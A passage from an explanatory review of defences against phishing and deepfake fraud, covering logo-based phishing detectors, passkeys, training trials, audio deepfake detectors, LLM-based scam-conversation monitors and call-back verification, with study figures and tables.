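Phishing that gets through can still be detected when someone clicks, because the fake login page usually has to look like a real one. Visual-similarity detectors look for this resemblance using a reference list of well-known brands' logos and genuine web domains. Phishpedia, a widely studied example, takes a screenshot of the page and uses a neural network to find the logo. A second network turns the logo into a list of numbers and compares it with the logos on the reference list. If the best match scores above a threshold but the page's domain doesn't belong to that brand, Phishpedia flags the page. It would therefore flag a page with PayPal's logo on an unknown domain, even if the domain were only an hour old. Other detectors compare the whole screenshot instead of the logo.

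Developers have reported high accuracy for these systems on curated test sets. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested them on 451,514 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 that imitated 270 brands. They put the overall drop in performance at 20.7%. The table gives results after they added newer logos and screenshots to the detectors' reference lists. Those lists covered 110 of the 270 brands.

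| Detector | Caught, known brands | Caught, all brands | Legitimate pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia (logo) | 88% | 70% | 16% |
| Involution (logo) | 85% | 67% | 4% |
| PhishIntention (logo and login form) | 66% | 53% | 0% |
| VisualPhishNet (screenshot) | 41% | 41% | 14% |
| PhishZoo (logo and keywords) | 86% | 86% | 94% |

PhishZoo has the highest recall across all brands only because it flags almost everything. PhishIntention avoided false alarms by also checking whether the page asked for a login, but this made it miss phishing pages that had no login form. Its measured false positive rate of zero also comes from only 100 legitimate websites, each captured 25 times, so the real rate could be a few percent.

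Phishpedia's main weakness is its reference list of logos. It caught 74% of the pages imitating known brands before Ji and colleagues added newer logos to the list, and 88% afterwards. Attackers also changed or removed logos in ways that a person in a hurry may not notice. One fake Facebook page wrote the name in capital letters and a different font, and other pages left the logo out.

Ji and colleagues took at most 1,000 pages from each group of similar designs, so unusual pages count for more in their test than in ordinary web traffic, and a detector might do better against the most common attacks. Newer designs could also replace the fixed list of brands with a general LLM that already recognises many of them. But the problem extends beyond visual matching. In *SoK*, Alam, Rahman and colleagues reviewed 55 academic methods for detecting phishing websites and found none that met all the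 review's requirements for functionality and security. Many methods risked more false alarms in practice because their developers had tested them on too narrow a range of legitimate pages.

### Making a mistake less costly

The expected loss from a campaign is roughly

n × (1 − r) × c × L,

where L is the average loss per click and the other letters have the same meanings as before. Detectors raise r and training tries to lower c. Access controls lower L, and because the terms multiply, halving L is worth as much as halving the number of missed emails. It also works regardless of how well the attacker writes.

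Passkeys are the clearest example. Users type their passwords, so an attacker can record them with a fake page and use them later. One-time codes are better but still vulnerable. KnowBe4 describes phishing kits that relay everything between the victim and the real Microsoft login page as the victim types. When the victim enters a genuine code, the attacker gets a logged-in session.

A passkey has no secret for the user to type. During setup, the device creates two linked keys: a public key, which the website stores, and a private key, which stays with the user's device or password manager. To log in, the website sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The browser offers the passkey only on the domain where the user created it, so a copied page at another address can't obtain a signature for the real site.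 The signed data also includes the page's address, so the real site would reject a signature made elsewhere. Each challenge is new, so an attacker can't reuse an old signature.

A passkey's protection depends on removing weaker ways to get into the account. If the website still accepts a password as a backup, an attacker can use a fake page to collect the password instead. An attacker can also persuade the help desk to reset the account. KnowBe4 describes attackers who posed as IT staff on Microsoft Teams and talked an employee into granting remote control of the computer. A passkey is little help once the attacker controls a device where the employee has already logged in.

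Least privilege limits the damage after a break-in by giving each account only the access its owner needs. An attacker who takes over a payroll clerk's account, for example, can't also read the research database. Czybik and colleagues recommend this along with dividing the network into separate parts, so that one infected computer can't reach everything else. These measures are sensible, but the study measured only clicks, so it doesn't show how much they would reduce losses. Tight permissions also slow employees down, since they sometimes need unusual access at short notice.

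Large trials of phishing training have had disappointing results. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. Employees who received training after failing a simulated phishing test failed later tests only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained employees. Recently completing the annual security course made no significant difference. If training had the same effect on LLM spear phishing, it would lower a 10% click rate to about 8%, which would hardly change an attacker's chance of deceiving at least one person in a large organisation.

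*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months. Showing a training page to people who clicked, which is the usual practice, did not make them more resistant and may have made them more likely to click again. But employees were good at reporting suspicious emails and kept doing so throughout the study. Training may therefore be more useful for getting early reports of a campaign than for stopping clicks.

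The Braunschweig figures are similarly mixed. Employees clicked on 4.1% of the handwritten generic emails, down from 5.3% and 7.0% in two exercises the year before. Training may explain some of the drop, although Czybik and colleagues note that holidays and inactive accounts could also explain it. Employees still clicked on spear phishing far more often than on generic phishing.

The main objection to relying on damage limitation is that much fraud requires no break-in. An accounts clerk who believes a forged invoice can log in with a passkey, use only the permissions the job requires and send the money to a criminal. APWG recorded an 88% increase in business email compromise attacks requesting wire transfers in the second quarter of 2026. Payment limits and a second approver can reduce the loss, but the second approver may see the same forged email chain and believe it too. Somebody still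 has to check whether the request is genuine, for example by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

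## Cloned voices, deepfakes and live conversations

A forged email chain is easier to believe when the boss seems to phone and confirm it. Software can now create deepfakes, which imitate a particular person's voice or face. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, mention a theft of $25 million that relied on a deepfake video call. One response is to detect synthetic speech and video automatically. Another is to judge what the caller is trying to get someone to do, whether or not the voice is synthetic.

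These approaches can give opposite results for the same call. A scammer who phones in their own voice and claims to work for the bank would pass a perfect deepfake detector. The same detector would flag a clinic's automated appointment reminder, or a caller who uses a speech synthesiser after losing their voice to illness. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) argues that identifying synthetic media and preventing deception are separate problems in live impersonation. Even a perfect detector might give its warning after the money has gone, or the person on the call might ignore it.

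Still, a synthetic voice is strong evidence of fraud when the caller claims to be a particular executive, since few executives have a reason to use a cloned voice on a call. A voice detector also works without information about the company's procedures. Its value depends largely on how accurate it is on real calls.

### From a sound wave to a score

A digital recording is a list of numbers that trace the sound wave. Detectors commonly work with 16,000 numbers per second and about four seconds of speech at a time. An encoder such as Wav2Vec 2.0 converts the wave into a list of features for each short slice of time. The encoder is a neural network that has learned the patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings. A second network, trained on clips labelled real or synthetic, combines these features into a score. Some detectors skip the encoder and use the wave directly, or use a spectrogram,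 a picture of how the sound's frequencies change over time.

Researchers usually summarise the results with the equal error rate (EER). Let m(t) be the share of synthetic clips that a detector misses at threshold t, and f(t) its false positive rate. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where

m(t) = f(t).

An EER of 5% means the detector misses 5% of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. The EER is convenient for comparing detectors, but finding the threshold requires knowing which test clips are synthetic. A phone company doesn't know which incoming calls are synthetic, so it has to choose a threshold in advance.

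### Why the test results disagree

In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight published detectors, without retraining them, on 53,628 clips in English and Spanish. The synthetic clips came from ten systems, most released or updated in 2025. Seven turn text into speech and three convert one person's voice into another's. The best detector had an EER of 28.98%. Four had an EER of 47% or more, which is close to guessing or worse (Sharma and Wang say five, but their results show four). If one call in a thousand used a cloned voice, about one in 400 of the best detector's alarms would be correct at its EER threshold.

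Most of the clips were copies that Sharma and Wang had altered to imitate transmission and editing. MP3 compression raised the best detector's EER from 26.7% to 48.4%, while strong white noise lowered it to 17.4%. Sharma and Wang suggest that noise may bring out other differences between real and synthetic speech. A simpler explanation is that the dataset contains noisy copies of the synthetic clips but not of the real ones. A detector that associates noise with synthetic speech would then score better than it should, and one that associates noise with real recordings would score worse. The error rate was already high on the unaltered clips, at 26.7%, so the main result doesn't depend on the effect of noise.

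Detectors do worse still when researchers set the threshold in advance. *Reality Check* (Schäfer and Steinebach, 2026) tested five detectors on recordings from social media. In one example, the F1-score fell from 0.91 with the equal error rate (EER) threshold to 0.65 with a threshold set in advance. On a second dataset, the F1-score was only 0.53 with the best threshold and 0.51 with one set in advance.

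People also seem to do badly, though a detector did much better in one large study. Müller and Choong ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about whether clips were real. They recognised 71.2% of the synthetic clips and 64.1% of the real ones. A reference detector averaged 94.5% accuracy on the same task. The paper's abstract gives 94.5% as a minimum across all conditions, but the detector's accuracy fell to 83.7% on voices from systems built like language models, which are among the most accessible systems.

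In a similar game in 2021, players had correctly identified 72.9% of synthetic clips and 72.7% of real ones. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech but no worse at hearing signs of synthesis. However, greater suspicion alone should have raised accuracy on synthetic clips, and it fell slightly. Synthetic voices may therefore have become harder to recognise, with the extra suspicion offsetting most of the effect on accuracy. The real clips also came from newer collections, which may have been harder to judge.

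Half of the clips in the game were synthetic, and the players were looking for fakes, as people do when they sort emails for a study. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) argues that studies that ignore everyday context overestimate how well people detect synthetic speech.

The detector's good result in the game is more likely due to similarities between its training data and the test clips than to a favourable threshold. Müller and Choong had trained it on public and internal recordings, and all the test clips came from public collections or publicly available voice systems. Even if no clip appeared in both sets, the detector may have learned from similar recordings or from the same voice generators. The threshold was presumably already set when people played, because the website showed them the detector's verdict after each answer.

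*ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that training data matters. The researchers trained the same detector design separately on eight datasets and tested each version on social media clips in 14 languages. The table compares two of these versions with the other tests.

| Detector | Training data | Test clips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong's reference detector | Public and internal recordings | Public collections, 138 voice systems | 94.5% accuracy |
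| Best detector in Sharma and Wang's test | ASVspoof 5 | Ten mostly recent voice systems | 28.98% EER |
| Li and colleagues' detector | SpoofCeleb | Social media, 14 languages | 27.65% EER |
| The same design | ASVspoof 2019 | Social media, 14 languages | 49.40% EER |

The version in the last row had an EER of 0.15% on test clips from its own dataset, so, like the older email classifiers, it failed on unfamiliar data. It also had the threshold problem. On an English-language set of social media clips, its EER was 7.25%, which implies about 93% accuracy at the best threshold, but its reported accuracy was only 56%.

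Training data doesn't fully explain a detector's performance, however. Another detector in Sharma and Wang's test was also trained on ASVspoof 5, and its EER was 51.53%. The test material can matter just as much. In *VoiceWukong* (Yan, Zhao and Wang, 2025), AASIST2 was the best of 12 detectors, with an EER of 13.50%, but it was the worst in Sharma and Wang's test, at 57.86%.

*Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud* (Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, 2026) reports the most encouraging result, that adding audio from real fraud to the training data significantly improved detection. Its dataset contains 352 fraudulent videos, mainly from scam advertisements, and 590 real clips. Detectors trained on standard datasets did poorly on this material, and adding artificial noise and compression to their training data helped only a little. The training and test sets contained different speakers,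 so the improvement didn't come just from recognizing particular voices. But advertisements are prepared recordings, and a detector trained on them may not do as well on live phone calls. Defenders would also need to keep collecting new examples as voice generators change.

### Faces on video calls

Ho and colleagues describe video detectors that look for irregularities within a single frame, unusual frequency patterns, and flicker or changes in a face from one frame to the next. Other detectors check blinking, gaze, or the slight changes in skin colour that a pulse produces. Newer generators can imitate or avoid many of these signs, and the compression used in video calls can erase others. During a call, a detector might therefore have to analyse degraded video from an unfamiliar generator.

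An alternative is to attach a record of origin, known as content credentials, to genuine media. Re-encoding or screen capture can strip this record. Even when it survives, it shows where the media came from, not whether the speaker is honest.

### Judging the conversation

A system that judges the conversation has to follow it over many turns, because a scammer may spend a long time building trust before asking for anything. Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues (2026), in *From Trust to Compromise*, designed PhishGate to do this in text chats. They first built a simulator that uses LLMs to generate phishing conversations. Earlier simulators stopped when the attacker asked for personal information, but this one counts an attack as successful when the simulated victim completes a harmful step outside the chat, such as entering a password on a fake website.

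PhishGate scores the risk of an ongoing chat. Several LLM agents look for manipulation tactics and estimate the level of risk. If the case is ambiguous, PhishGate retrieves relevant information to check whether the conversation is consistent. Suppose a recruiter chats pleasantly about a job, then sends a link to an applicant portal and asks the candidate to log in that day. The pressure might raise the risk score to an intermediate level, and a lookup might then show that the employer uses a different portal.

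Tewari and colleagues tested PhishGate with four LLMs and found that it detected phishing conversations better than an existing real-time method. They also describe LLM-based defence as brittle. The victims were simulated, so the test can't show whether a real person would have listened to a warning.

Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) provide more detailed figures for a similar task in *Beyond Detection*. They wrote 240 rental scams and 60 legitimate rental chats, then revealed each one gradually to five LLMs. At each stage, the model could let the chat continue, recommend verification, warn the user or stop the chat. It also had to identify what was wrong, such as an agent with no authority or a payment link that wasn't the company's own.

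| Model | Intervened in scams | Intervened and named the right problem | Intervened in legitimate chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24.2% | 11.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 44.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 34.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 81.3% | 1.7% |

All of Claude's interventions in scams came before the scammer made the harmful request, when they are most useful. Its false alarm rate of 1.7% comes from one false alarm in 60 legitimate chats, so the true rate could be several times higher. Xu and colleagues also wrote the scammers' messages in advance, whereas a real scammer could respond to the user's doubts or switch to a different story.

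Naming the right problem matters because it determines what the user should check. If the agent is genuine but the payment link is false, confirming the agent's identity would falsely reassure the user. Claude had the most trouble with scammers who had no control over the property they were offering. It intervened in 51 of those 60 cases but initially gave the right reason in only 16. Llama intervened more often when scams were written in an obviously suspicious style (32.5%) than in neutral language (17.5%). Claude named the right problem equally often in both styles.

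### Warnings during a phone call

Phone calls leave less time to think than text chats. Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, built a detector that scores the audio directly, without first producing a transcript. It gives its first score after 10 seconds and a new one every 2 seconds, each based on the latest 10 seconds of speech. It then combines all the window scores so far, s₁ to s_N, into one score for the call:

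S = Σ sᵢ e^(q sᵢ) / Σ e^(q sᵢ).

The detector learns q in training. If q is positive, high scores count for more than low ones. For example, if q were 5, a call with window scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 would score 0.87, compared with an ordinary average of 0.37. One suspicious passage can therefore raise the score of a mostly harmless call, but the same may happen when an honest caller says something that sounds suspicious.

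In the English test, a randomly chosen scam call had a 99.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Synthetic voices read both the scam and the legitimate scripts, so the detector could not have told them apart by recognising synthetic speech. This supports the idea that software can identify a scam call without deciding whether the voice is real. But the training and test scripts came from the same collection, and real calls are messier. Vo and colleagues trained the detector to classify complete calls, and they say predicting a scam early in a call still needs work.

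General LLMs may detect scam calls more reliably from transcripts than from raw audio, as they did in *Poster* (2026), a test on 100 phone calls in Turkish. Correcting the automatic transcripts by hand made almost no difference. The main problem with audio was that content filters blocked calls containing swearing, threats or impersonation of the police, which are common in scams. A company could probably fix this more easily than a model's failure to understand the call.

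A detector that waits for more of the conversation has more evidence but leaves less time for a warning. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) describes this trade-off in earlier experiments with live LLM warnings and lists low recall among their problems. People may also ignore a timely warning. Chen and colleagues' survey of LLM-written phishing describes an experiment with LLM-driven phone calls in which about half of the victims disclosed sensitive information, including one-third despite a clear warning.

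*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) proposes making warnings more convincing by predicting the scammer's next move. If a phone displayed "the caller will probably ask you to move your money to a safe account" and the caller then did, the user would have a specific reason to hang up. This seems more persuasive than a percentage, although a wrong prediction could make a scammer look honest.

Ho and colleagues propose testing defences on whole scenarios, including the recipient's response. Each scenario would specify the people involved, the requested action and when the recipient could carry it out. The researchers would compare four conditions: no automated defence, a deepfake detector alone, analysis of the conversation alone, and both together. For each, they would measure the share of attacks that fail and the share of legitimate conversations that continue without unnecessary interruption.

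Testing scams without a defence is important because many fail anyway. If 60% of attacks failed without a defence and 75% failed with one, the defence would have raised the failure rate by only 15 percentage points. Timing also matters, and Ho and colleagues measure it by subtracting the time of the intervention from the time when the recipient could act. A positive result means the warning came early enough.

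Ho and colleagues give the example of a caller who poses as a chief executive and asks a finance employee for an urgent, confidential transfer. The caller wants to skip the approval form and says there is no time to ask the chief financial officer. Someone analyzing the conversation would note the unverified authority, the departure from normal procedure and the growing pressure. Any of these can occur in an honest call, so Ho and colleagues want each attack paired with a legitimate request that sounds similar. They have not yet run this comparison, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to show that people or LLMs can label such signs consistently. Conversation analysis also requires access to what people say, which is a serious loss of privacy if the software listens to every call.

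### Chatbots that talk to scammers

Some researchers use LLMs to collect information from scammers instead of warning their targets. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a system that posed as a victim and talked to real scammers for five months. One aim is to learn which bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets scammers use to receive money. Banks can share the account details and watch for payments to them. This could protect people who never install a detector, and it works equally well against human and synthetic voices.

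*Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a similar system called Chatterbox, which answers unsolicited text messages and keeps the conversation going. When a scammer asks for something Chatterbox can't do, it invents an excuse, such as not owning an Android phone, and suggests an alternative. Chatterbox focuses on slow scams whose purpose isn't obvious at first, so it provides less evidence about urgent calls from someone posing as a bank.

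The number of accounts collected is a poor measure of success on its own, because scammers can open or buy new ones and a bank has to act before the scammers move the money. Reporting the wrong account could also cause trouble for an innocent person. A better evaluation would follow the reported accounts and estimate how many payments the banks stopped because of the reports.

### Calling back

A call-back check avoids having to judge the voice. The recipient ends the call, finds a number in a source the caller did not supply, such as a bank card or an existing contract, and rings it. In the finance example, the employee would call the chief executive's usual number and ask about the transfer. Even a perfect voice clone wouldn't help the attacker, because the new call would reach the real executive.

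Ho and colleagues recommend making such checks easy to start during a suspicious conversation. They also describe an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive, which failed when the recipient asked a question that relied on shared knowledge. Asking such a question is quicker than calling back, but an attacker who has researched the executive may know the answer.

Calling back takes time, so it makes more sense for large payments, changes to bank details and password resets than for every call. A company can require it for these requests regardless of a detector's result. The check then doesn't depend on an employee feeling suspicious, and staff can call back without seeming to accuse their manager of lying.

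The check can still fail if an attacker has taken over the real person's phone number or changed the number in the company's records. It also has to reach someone who can confirm the particular request. A dishonest letting agent's office might confirm that the agent works there but know nothing about the flat on offer. Someone who has met a scammer only online may have no independent number to call.
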